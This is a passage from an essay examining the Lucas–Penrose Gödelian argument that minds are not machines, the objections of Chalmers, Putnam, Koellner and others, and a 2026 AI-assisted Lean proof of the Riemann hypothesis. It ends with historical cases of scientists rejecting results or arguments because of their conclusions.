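Penrose brought the argument to a much wider public in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He used Turing's theorem instead of Gödel's, and he considered the methods of proof that mathematicians share rather than a contest between one person and one machine. He concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths by following an algorithm that they could know to be sound. If they knew such an algorithm and knew that it was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, even though the algorithm could not prove that sentence.

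This leaves open the possibility that mathematicians follow an algorithm they could never know to be sound. Penrose found this not credible. Mathematicians accept a result when they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious, not on the authority of obscure rules. He thought they were right about how they work, and if so, they should be able to inspect their own methods.

### Penrose's 1994 argument, line by line

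In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose added an argument that does not require anyone to examine the algorithm. Nine commentators discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose (1996) replied that he was surprised only one of them, the philosopher David Chalmers, had addressed what he considered its central new argument. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner calls this argument the most sophisticated one for the first of Gödel's alternatives.

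The speaker is an idealised mathematician. "I am F" means "the formal system F captures all my methods of proof", and F′ is F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom.

1. There is a definite body of methods by which people can in principle prove mathematical statements beyond doubt. Call these my methods. (Premise)
2. My methods are sound, and I can see that they are. (Premise)
3. I am F. (Supposition, for the sake of argument)
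4. So F is sound. (From 2 and 3)
5. F′ is a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies. (Premise)
6. F′ is sound, because adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound. (From 3 and 4)
7. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it. (From 5, 6 and Gödel's first theorem)
8. My reasoning from line 3 to the truth of G(F′) used only my methods. (Premise)
9. So F can prove "if I am F, then G(F′)". F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can prove G(F′). (From 3 and 8)
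10. Lines 7 and 9 contradict each other, so I am not F.

The mathematician can repeat this for any other system that someone might put in place of F.

Penrose supports line 1 by distinguishing what individual mathematicians do from the standard they aim at. Mathematicians publish mistakes, but others can find and correct them, and the argument concerns the standard they use to make those corrections. Penrose therefore sets aside carelessness, fatigue and death.

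In support of line 2, he points out that a proof is meant to make people believe its conclusion. A mathematician who trusts her methods of proof already believes that what they prove is true, so she should accept that they are sound. But if a system can make unrestricted claims about its own beliefs, its belief in its own soundness can lead to paradox. Penrose therefore requires soundness only for claims that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is such a claim, because a computer could check the even numbers in turn and stop only at a counterexample. G(F′) is another, since it amounts to saying that a search through the proofs of F′ will never find a contradiction.

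Line 5 is more than a formality, because "I am F" is a statement about a mathematician and her methods, which the language of arithmetic has no words for. Penrose acknowledged that readers might worry about how a formal system could use such a statement. Koellner found that a precise version of the argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements containing those same notions, which is where many logical paradoxes arise.

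The contradiction depends on line 8, which makes the mathematician's own reasoning part of what F can do. Without that line, she would know something about F′ that F′ cannot prove, but only by using methods that F may not capture.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) supposes that I know that I am F, whereas Penrose supposes only that I am F. Chalmers's version would show only that nobody could discover which system they are, though he thought even this would threaten the prospects of AI. From his weaker supposition, Penrose concludes that no system people could ever come to know captures their methods, whether or not they believe it does.

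Chalmers felt the argument reached its conclusion "as if by magic" and was tempted to ask why F couldn't reason in the same way. At first he saw no decisive refutation, but he eventually blamed the claim in line 2 that I can see my methods are sound.

### What the brain would have to do

If Penrose is right, mathematicians can do things that no computer can. They do these things with their brains, so no computer could fully simulate a brain. But a computer can apparently simulate the established laws of physics to any desired accuracy, except for the random events in quantum theory, and random events would not give anyone mathematical insight. Penrose therefore concluded that the brain uses an undiscovered physical law.

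He looked for it in a part of quantum theory he already thought was unsatisfactory. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, which changes smoothly over time. When someone measures the particle, only one of the states appears, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Penrose considered these two procedures inconsistent. He proposed that gravity makes superpositions unstable, so they break down after a certain time even if nobody measures anything. The outcome would be neither random nor computable.

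Penrose and Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The proteins in them would enter a superposition of different shapes, probably across at least thousands of neurons. When the superposition broke down, the resulting shapes would alter the strength of many connections between neurons at once. Penrose conceded that the theory he needed did not exist yet, and he expected a revolution in physics at least as great as Einstein's theory of gravity.

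It isn't even enough for the new law to be non-computable. A hypothetical computer could have an oracle, a device that always correctly determines whether an ordinary program will stop. No ordinary computer can do this, but a version of Gödel's reasoning applies to the computer with the oracle too, and to computers with more powerful oracles. If the argument shows that people are not computers, it also shows that they are not any of these machines. Penrose accepted that his missing theory would have to go beyond all of them.

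Some physicists have since extended the idea from the mind to the physical world. *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument" …* argues that no purely algorithmic theory of everything could answer every physically meaningful question.

Lucas proposed no new physics. He thought scientists could go on studying the brain without limit, but that no mechanical explanation of the mind would ever be complete. He discussed Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have ideas of its own. Lucas said that if such a machine could answer its own Gödel question, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine. His conclusion therefore allows for artificial minds, provided their abilities don't follow from their parts and rules.

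### Why most experts did not believe it

Most computer scientists and philosophers who considered the argument rejected it. Many thought that the brain is a physical object and that computers can in principle simulate physical objects. This belief rested on the success of physics, not on any view about Gödel's theorems, so it was independent evidence against the argument's conclusion. The evidence was indirect, though, because nobody had simulated a human brain.

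Penrose's physical proposals made the conclusion look even less likely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in neurons because the brain is too warm and its material too "floppy". Penrose agreed that explaining how a superposition could last in microtubules and spread between neurons was a fundamental problem. Chalmers doubted that the proposal would explain consciousness even if true, because it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

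In his review *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott held that the quantum theory of consciousness was plausible only if the Gödelian argument was sound, so the theory could not also support the argument. Penrose replied that physicists needed a new theory of measurement for reasons unrelated to minds. But those reasons would not show that the new theory was non-computable, and Penrose called his own grounds for expecting this "far from conclusive".

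Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, objected to Lucas's argument without maintaining that mechanism was true. He did not believe that what looked like a "logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter, though he said he was not competent to criticise Lucas's account of Gödel's procedure.

Lucas and Penrose started from different views of what was probable. Lucas thought that people do not appear to be machines, and that mechanists have to show this appearance is wrong. He regarded mechanism as a background assumption of his time, much as materialism had been in the late nineteenth century. He also welcomed the conclusion that minds are not machines, because he thought it removed perhaps the strongest argument against human freedom.

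Penrose, by contrast, said he was close to believing that minds are computers until he attended lectures on logic at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, as a graduate student in geometry. He learned there that people can go beyond any system of rules they trust, and this changed his mind about computation. He described himself at that time as a rationalist and an atheist who was not looking for support for anything mystical.

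Penrose also thought it improbable that people's mathematical ability comes from an algorithm. Such an algorithm would have to deal with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, since mathematicians can recognise the truth of Gödel sentences for those axioms. Such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He found it easier to believe that natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which later turned out to be useful in mathematics.

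He was puzzled that even dispassionate critics seemed to presume that any form of the argument must contain a flaw. His complaint is fair against anyone who believed in mechanism only out of habit. It has less force against critics who relied on findings about the brain from physics and biology, though to refute him they still had to say which step was wrong.

Lucas said that each of his critics attacked a different point in his argument and accepted the points the others attacked. By 1990 this disagreement had increasingly persuaded him that he was "not entirely wrong".

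## What was wrong with the Gödelian argument, and what does the dispute show?

Lucas was encouraged that his critics each blamed a different step in his argument. He was right that they disagreed. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing but "do not agree so well on what is wrong" with them. Whether this disagreement should encourage Lucas depends on what the diagnoses are, and especially on whether they are mutually exclusive.

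### Are mathematicians consistent?

Lucas's argument applies only to consistent systems, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that people often give wrong answers, and later critics developed the point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes A. Hutton's argument that there is some chance we are inconsistent, so anyone who flatly asserts that we are consistent is claiming to be infallible. McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe published it in 1879, and nobody found the error until Percy Heawood did in 1890.

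Lucas and Penrose both answered that mathematicians withdraw their mistakes when they notice them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, a review of Penrose's second book, agreed but used this point against their argument. A program that imitates people who change their minds must be able to change its own answers, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

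Turing proved that no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program will stop. But a program that is allowed to change its answer can always end with the right one. It first answers "it never stops", then runs the other program, and changes its answer if that program stops. Turing's theorem does not rule this out, because the program never indicates that an answer is final.

Penrose could reply that he meant the results that would survive every correction, which is the standard mathematicians aim for. Putnam thought that this changed the subject. Discovering the program that an actual mathematician's brain runs would be a great feat, but discovering the one an ideal mathematician's brain would run is a different task, because it requires deciding what ideal mathematics is like. If no program captures our standards for good mathematics, Putnam wrote, that is "hardly a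 problem for physics". Penrose therefore has to choose between actual mathematicians, who contradict themselves, and ideal ones, who are consistent but tell us little about brains.

Chalmers did not want to base his objection to the Gödelian argument on human error. If human error were the only problem with the argument, no sound system could reproduce all our arithmetical abilities, and we would apparently need to be unsound to recognise Gödel sentences as true. He found this consequence so implausible that he concluded the argument's deepest fault must lie elsewhere, which helped him decide where to look next.

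### Do they know that they are consistent?

Even if human mathematics is consistent, Lucas has to know that it is. A machine that works by system F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)" just as Lucas can. To see that G(F) is true, a human mind must also know that F is consistent, and Lucas has not shown that it does. Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas published his 1961 paper. In 1960 Putnam also criticised in print an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

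Lucas replied that logicians do prove systems consistent using principles from outside them, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic. But those principles must be consistent too, as Lucas acknowledged, and nobody has principles outside the whole of their own mathematics to use. Lucas also suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all. That may be so, but it would not show that they are consistent.

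In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) showed how much knowledge Lucas's argument requires. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers, which was still unsolved in 2018. If we add the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, the resulting system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. This follows from Georg Kreisel's proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that a certain search through the numbers will never find a counterexample. If the hypothesis is false, Peano arithmetic can verify the counterexample, so the enlarged system contradicts itself. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Anyone who knew in 2018 whether this system was consistent would therefore also have known whether the Riemann hypothesis was true.

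Lucas could answer that an ideal mathematician would know whether the system is consistent. But he needs a mathematician who can tell this for any given system, and no computer can do that. If he assumes that people can do it in principle, he assumes that they are not computers, which is what he set out to prove.

Cheng discusses a theorem from Stanislaw Krajewski's work that makes the same difficulty precise. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical rule that answers every consistent machine with a sentence the machine cannot produce. It may also answer some inconsistent ones. Then the rule's answers, taken together, are inconsistent. If they were consistent, some consistent machine could list exactly those answers. The rule would have to give that machine a sentence missing from the list, but every sentence the rule gives is on the list. For instance, if Lucas answered every machine with its Gödel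 sentence, he would assert a falsehood whenever the machine was inconsistent. To avoid this he would have to pick out the consistent machines, which no mechanical method can do.

David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had not shown he could produce all the extra arithmetic he credited to human minds. Lucas replied that he needed only one sentence that a mind could see to be true and a machine could not produce. But that sentence has to be the one for the machine that supposedly matches his own mind, and this is the machine he has the least hope of showing to be consistent from outside.

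### Machines that do not know which machine they are

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that nobody can write down a machine's Gödel sentence without understanding the machine well. The program that matches a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. On this view, Lucas has shown at most that either no program captures human arithmetic or people could never understand the one that does. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him.

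Putnam imagined the program as a volume of code the size of the New York telephone book. People could own this book and still have no idea whether the program printed only truths. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too complicated for anyone to write down, but not programs that can be written down and still not be fully understood.

Penrose had also argued that if a system captured our methods, we could check its axioms and rules one at a time, because mathematicians would never rely on a rule they found dubious. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a whole brain, or even an ordinary neural network, contains nothing that looks like an axiom or a rule of inference. Logicians can always construct a list of axioms and rules with the same output, but a single "rule" might be as complicated as the original network, and people could use it soundly without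 being able to check it.

These objections show that Lucas's reasoning has a gap, but not that nobody could fill it. In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt studied this question by writing down assumptions about arithmetic, truth and what an ideal mathematician can know. He assumed that she knows every truth of logic and everything that follows from what she knows, that she knows only truths, and that whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it. Koellner points out that most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so these assumptions are extremely generous to Lucas. Reinhardt, and later Timothy Carlson, worked out which versions of mechanism the assumptions allow.

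| Claim about the ideal mathematician | Do the assumptions allow it? |
|---|---|
| Some machine has exactly her mathematical output | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some machine has exactly her mathematical output | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that she knows has exactly her mathematical output | No (Reinhardt) |

The first claim, mechanism, is consistent with the assumptions, so no argument from those assumptions alone can refute it. The last two claims differ as knowing that some lottery ticket will win differs from knowing which one will. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have correctly seen that the third claim is impossible and wrongly inferred that the first is too. To refute mechanism, they would need more assumptions, which Penrose's 1994 argument adds.

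### The trouble with knowing that one is sound

One premise of Penrose's 1994 argument is that I can see that my methods are sound. Chalmers thought this premise leads to a contradiction by itself. His derivation, which adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb, concerns any thinker who can do basic arithmetic. When she is certain of something, she is also certain that she believes it. She knows this about herself, and she knows that she can draw simple inferences. She is also certain that her beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's method one can construct a sentence S that is true exactly when she does not believe S. Then:

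1. If she believed S, she would believe that she believes S.
2. She would also believe that she does not believe S, because that follows from S.
3. So if she believed S, she would believe a contradiction.
4. She can work this out herself, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S.
5. She is certain that her beliefs are consistent. So she concludes that she does not believe S, which means that S is true.
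6. Now she believes S, and by line 3 she believes a contradiction.

The derivation never assumes that she is a computer. Penrose had derived a contradiction from several assumptions and rejected one of them, "I am F". Chalmers showed that a similar contradiction arises without that assumption, and concluded that the premise about knowing one's own soundness was at fault. He wrote that we may be sound but cannot know it "unassailably", and credited Daryl McCullough with largely convincing him. McCullough remarked that Penrose's argument is less persuasive to people who are untroubled by the possibility that their reasoning is unsound.

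Penrose responded by claiming soundness only for statements that a particular computation never stops. This blocks Chalmers's derivation, since a statement about what a person believes need not be of that kind. But "I am F" is also a statement about a person, and Penrose's argument has to reason from it. He therefore needs rules for truth and knowledge that permit his own reasoning but block Chalmers's.

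Logicians have looked for such rules. An old difficulty is that the sentence "this sentence is not true" leads to a contradiction if truth applies without restriction to sentences about truth. Cheng lists Stewart Shapiro and Per Lindström among those who have analysed Penrose's argument closely. Shapiro found that the argument's premises are inconsistent if it uses unrestricted notions of truth and knowability. Restricting these notions in the usual ways either breaks the reasoning or requires further assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Lindström noted that people commonly agreed that the argument was inconclusive, but that it was less clear exactly why.

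Koellner then formalised the argument using a theory by Solomon Feferman, in which truth can apply to sentences about truth without contradiction. The resulting system proves Gödel's disjunction, that either minds surpass machines or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. But Penrose's argument fails in this system, and when the two alternatives concern only arithmetic, the system can neither prove nor refute either of them. Gödel had hoped that resolving the paradoxes about truth would lead to a clear proof that minds are not machines, but Koellner's system does not provide one.

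*Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows more broadly that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of Penrose's argument. It also describes a reasonable theory in which his general strategy produces a sound argument. According to the paper, however, that argument is implausible as a case against mechanism because it depends on a pathological feature.

### A machine that checks itself

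Most of these critics accept that a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that it can, in a different sense.

Gödel's second theorem concerns a single sentence, which says that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an endless series of sentences, one for each number: 0 is not the code of such a proof, 1 is not, and so on. Peano arithmetic can prove each of them. A program can also produce the proof for any given number, and Peano arithmetic can prove that this program always succeeds. Artemov calls the program together with the proof that it always succeeds a selector proof.

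The program takes a proposed proof and measures how complicated its formulas are. Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all its statements at once, but it can define truth for statements up to any given level of complexity. The program chooses a definition that covers the proposed proof and shows that every line is true by that definition. The proof cannot end with 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 is not true by that definition.

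Artemov thinks that the series expresses what mathematicians originally meant by consistency, and that Gödel's single sentence is a stronger claim. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are also true of structures that contain extra, infinite "numbers", and the single sentence has to hold for these too, although none of them is the code of an actual proof. If he is right, machines are not barred from establishing their own consistency, and he concludes that this undercuts Lucas and Penrose.

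It undercuts them only partly. Artemov agrees that the machine still cannot prove Gödel's single sentence, which Lucas says he can see to be true. Lucas could add that a person who knows the program works for every number would go on to assert the single sentence. But she can do so only because she trusts Peano arithmetic, which again raises the question of how she knows she may trust it. A trick program could also meet the formal definition of a selector proof without giving anyone a reason to believe in consistency. Given a real proof of a contradiction, it could use the contradiction to "prove" that there was none. Artemov therefore also requires an informal judgment that the proof is genuine, and he points out that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgment that the single sentence expresses consistency.

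### What the disagreement is evidence of

Most of the objections to Lucas are compatible, unlike the replies to Zeno's arrow from Aristotle and modern mathematicians, since Aristotle blamed a premise that the mathematicians accept. Mathematicians may be inconsistent in practice, unable to know that an idealised version of their methods is consistent, and unable to recognise the program that captures those methods. Lucas needs all three objections to fail. A reader who thought each had a 70% chance of failing, and treated them as independent, would give him about a 34% chance of surviving all three, without being sure of any particular mistake.

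Lucas said that his critics accepted points that other critics attacked, but they often granted these points only for the sake of argument. Granting a premise in order to attack another one gives it no support. Chalmers granted that we are sound so that he could look for a deeper problem, although he had some sympathy with the idea. Koellner gave the ideal mathematician enormous powers because he thought a more charitable criticism was a stronger one, but he remained sceptical of the whole idealisation.

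People also disagree partly because there is more than one Gödelian argument. Putnam thought Lucas had confused the very complex mathematical statement to which Gödel's theorem would apply with the ordinary claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent. He thought Penrose had made a different, less technical mistake.

Disagreement among critics is weak evidence by itself, because they may propose different imaginary flaws in a sound argument or find different real flaws in a bad one. To tell these cases apart, one has to check whether the objections survive the defenders' replies. Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections have held up well, and Reinhardt's results show that no argument from his generous assumptions can avoid them. Critics of the Gödelian argument disagreed mostly because it has several real flaws, so Lucas should not have taken their disagreement as encouragement.

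### Who rejected the argument for its conclusion?

Penrose complained that even dispassionate critics presumed the argument must contain a flaw, but the published record contains few clear examples of people who rejected it on that presumption alone. Turing had answered this sort of argument before Lucas wrote his paper, and Putnam gave Lucas his objection before the paper came out. Gödel believed the conclusion, so he cannot have been prejudiced against it, but he was still unhappy with Nagel and Newman's version because he could not rule out a sound machine with our mathematical powers.

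Among the early critics, Whiteley, who suspected a conjuring trick, came closest to rejecting the argument because of its conclusion. But he also offered the sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that this is true and assert it, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. If being unable to assert one particular truth shows that a machine is not a mind, then Lucas is not a mind either. Whiteley's objection is that the argument proves too much, and it requires no view about mechanism. Other philosophers have disputed how similar Lucas's case is to the machine's.

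Chalmers gives the best account of looking for a flaw that was not obvious. He called the argument challenging and settled on his diagnosis only after reflection.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) argues that Penrose's reasoning must contain a mistake. The reasoning includes a procedure that turns the description of any machine into a sentence. A machine could follow this procedure, but the argument is supposed to show that no machine can do what the procedure does. The paper says that this conflict shows only that "such an error must exist", and it credits Koellner with finding the specific error. This differs from rejecting an argument because its conclusion is improbable, since the objection relies on a conflict within the argument itself.

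Putnam did appeal to authority when he complained that Penrose gave no weight to the fact that all experts in mathematical logic rejected Lucas's argument. But he spent most of the review explaining what he thought the fallacies were.

This record is incomplete because someone who disbelieves the conclusion but has no specific objection to the argument has little to publish. Many computer scientists, for example, may have dismissed the argument only because they already accepted mechanism.

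### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the release as a four-page note and computer code, with no paper. The proof consists of 17 million lines written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

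Lucas's argument was always about what formal systems cannot prove, so the proof does not refute it. Everything Lean accepts is a theorem of a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove.

The proof does weaken one reason for finding Penrose's conclusion plausible. He held that mathematics depends on an understanding no computation can reproduce. Someone who believed this could reasonably have expected computers to contribute little to the deepest problems in number theory. A defender of Penrose can still say that Alpöge supplied the understanding during those months of work. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, make that reply harder to defend.

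The proof also settles the example Koellner used in 2018. We now know that adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system, because programs checked a proof that no human has read in full. Penrose had said that mathematicians accept a result when they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious. Each step in Alpöge's proof is simple, but people are relying on computers to have checked the steps.

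De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling such a thing a proof. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can share and understand them. A reader can in principle check an ordinary proof for herself, and she learns why the theorem is true. In their view, AI proofs have not yet provided this insight. Formal proofs may therefore be the wrong ideal, even though a computer can check them far more strictly than people can check ordinary proofs.

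This may be a good account of what mathematicians want, but it does little to support the Gödelian argument. Koellner defines mechanism as a thesis about mathematical output, and a correct proof is output whether or not the machine understood it. If mechanism also covers understanding, this proof could show at most that one program lacked understanding in one case. People may still come to understand the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

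Mechanism, the thesis that Lucas and Penrose attacked, concerns everything an ideal mathematician could ever prove. So any finite record of proofs, by people or machines, is compatible with both of Gödel's alternatives. A string of AI proofs can change how likely mechanism seems, as evidence from brain science can, but it cannot decide between the alternatives in the way Lucas hoped Gödel's theorem would.

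Penrose was still defending his argument at the Gödel centenary in 2006 and in a 2011 chapter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes it, without endorsing it, among 14 challenges to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. According to the paper's summary of the argument, insightful people can see that many formal systems are consistent. That is true, but the argument works only if they can see that the one system that captures their own mathematics is consistent.

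### What a quick dismissal would have missed

People who rejected the Gödelian argument early were right that it does not establish its conclusion. But its flaws show only that Gödel's theorems do not refute mechanism. The case for mechanism still rests on the independent evidence from physics and biology that these people had from the start.

Someone who dismissed the argument without studying it further would also have missed what is true in it. Under Reinhardt's assumptions, an ideal mathematician could be a machine and know that she was one, but could not know which machine she was. If Chalmers is right, any thinker of the kind he describes who is certain of her own consistency contradicts herself, whether or not she is a machine. A mechanist who ignored the argument could easily have gone on believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine could understand itself completely and prove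 that its own reasoning was sound. Critics discovered these limits, or stated them precisely, while working out why the argument failed.

The case offers only limited support for rejecting other arguments in the same way. Both sides accepted Gödel's theorems, so the mistake had to be in the few premises that Lucas and Penrose had added. Critics could state those premises precisely enough to derive a contradiction from one, or to prove that no argument from certain assumptions would work. An argument about ancient history or a future technology usually has vaguer premises, and critics may never show conclusively which one is false, so someone who rejects it has to rely more on independent evidence against its conclusion.

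Critics of the Gödelian argument also had plenty of time, because no urgent decision depended on whether minds are machines. Chalmers published his diagnosis about a year after Penrose's book, and Koellner's formal analysis appeared in 2018.

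## How has rejection by conclusion fared in mathematics and science?

Nobody has settled whether minds are machines, so people who rejected the Gödelian argument still don't know whether its conclusion is false. Experiments or proofs later settled some other disputes.

### Results that contradicted well-tested beliefs

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and CERN was sending a beam of them 730 km through the Earth's crust to OPERA's detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. They seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second before light would have, implying a speed about one part in 40,000 greater than that of light. The team had searched for a mistake for months, and the effect was about six times the estimated uncertainty.

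Most physicists still expected an error. Relativity had passed a century of tests. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star some 168,000 light years away had also reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had beaten light by OPERA's margin, they would have arrived about four years early. This evidence was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos with the energy of OPERA's, travelling at the speed OPERA reported, should have lost much of that energy on the way, and OPERA's neutrinos had not.

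OPERA's physicists first checked whether the error came from CERN's long neutrino pulses, which had forced them to estimate statistically when each neutrino set off. That autumn CERN sent very short pulses instead, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early by about the same amount. But the repeat used the same timing equipment. In early 2012 the team traced most of the effect to a badly connected optical-fibre cable, and found that a second fault, in a clock, had partly offset it.

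Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, used a different detector on the same beam and found that the neutrinos arrived when light would have. The corrected version of OPERA's own paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), reports the same result from 15,223 neutrino events. The sceptics were right to doubt the original faster-than-light result, though they could not have known that a cable was at fault.

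In the same year, Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition. In one of them, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the curtain only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly 53.1% of the time. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

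Critics replied that casinos still make money. A gambler who could foresee red or black three percentage points better than chance would win steadily at roulette. Bem could answer that the students did no better than chance with pictures that were not erotic. But precognition would also contradict a great deal of physics, and most psychologists concluded that something was wrong with the experiments.

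They then had to ask what was wrong, because Bem had used the ordinary methods of the field. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in 2011 that those methods gave researchers enough freedom to support an impossible conclusion. By choosing when to stop collecting data and which factors to adjust for, they obtained a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people about a year and a half younger. In 2023 a large group that included believers and sceptics published a repeat of the curtain experiment with more than 2,000 participants and an analysis fixed in advance. The hit rate was just under 50%. Bem still has defenders, and he has published a combined analysis of 90 experiments that favours precognition. Most psychologists think the original result was a false positive, and the affair led many of them to distrust other findings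 that rested on the same methods.

### Absurd conclusions that were true

In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a French Academy of Sciences competition. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, preferred the theory that light consists of particles. He worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge would arrive there in step and reinforce one another. According to the usual story, Poisson considered this absurd enough to refute the theory. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and saw the spot.

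Historians have questioned how much weight Poisson or the other judges put on the bright spot that Fresnel's wave theory predicted at the center of a disk's shadow. Regardless, nobody had good grounds for calling the prediction absurd. Ordinary shadows don't have such a spot because ordinary objects are too irregular and ordinary lamps too large. Two astronomers had seen such spots about a century earlier, but their observations had been forgotten.

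Girolamo Saccheri, an Italian Jesuit, made a purer mistake of this kind in 1733. He wanted to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines by showing that its denial leads to a contradiction. He drew a four-sided figure with two equal sides at right angles to its base. The two upper angles must be equal, and Euclid's postulate makes them right angles. Saccheri showed they could not be obtuse, given Euclid's other assumptions. He then supposed they were acute and derived one theorem after another without finding a contradiction. Some were very strange. For example, two straight lines could approach each other forever without meeting.

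Saccheri declared the hypothesis of the acute angle false because it was "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". His argument treated an infinitely distant point like an ordinary one, and he admitted that this refutation was less clear than his refutation of the obtuse angle. About a century later, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai developed the same strange theorems into a new geometry, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that it is consistent if Euclid's is. Saccheri had treated an unfamiliar conclusion as a contradictory one.

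Arthur Eddington's error is harder to excuse, because he understood the argument so well. In January 1935 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, then 24, told the Royal Astronomical Society that a white dwarf, the burnt-out remains of a star, cannot have more than a certain mass. A white dwarf has no fuel left, and only the resistance of its electrons to being squeezed holds it up. For a star of mass M and density ρ:

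1. Gravity requires a central pressure proportional to M^(2/3) × ρ^(4/3).
2. While the electrons move much more slowly than light, their pressure is proportional to ρ^(5/3). This grows faster with density than what gravity requires, so the star can shrink until the two balance.
3. In a heavier star, gravity squeezes the electrons until they move at nearly the speed of light. Their pressure then grows only as ρ^(4/3).
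4. Density now has the same effect on both sides, so shrinking no longer helps. The two sides balance for only one mass, which is about 1.4 times that of the Sun. A heavier star goes on contracting.

Eddington spoke next. He saw that such a star would shrink to a few kilometres across, when its gravity would be strong enough to trap its light. We now call this a black hole. He thought that this came close to reducing the formula in line 3 to absurdity, and that there should be "a law of Nature" to stop a star from behaving like that. To avoid this conclusion, he attacked the way Chandrasekhar had combined relativity with quantum theory. Leading quantum physicists told Chandrasekhar privately that Eddington was wrong but did not say so publicly, and many astronomers deferred to Eddington for years. Observers later found plenty of evidence for black holes, and Chandrasekhar shared the Nobel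 Prize in 1983.

### Two arguments about catastrophe

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met at Berkeley, and Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An explosion could heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could rule this out from experience, because nobody had heated air to such temperatures.

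Hans Bethe soon calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs. For the fire to spread, nitrogen fusion has to produce energy faster than the hot gas loses it by radiation. They deliberately assumed that the nuclei would react more readily than was likely, and still found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion produced it at every temperature. But they called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

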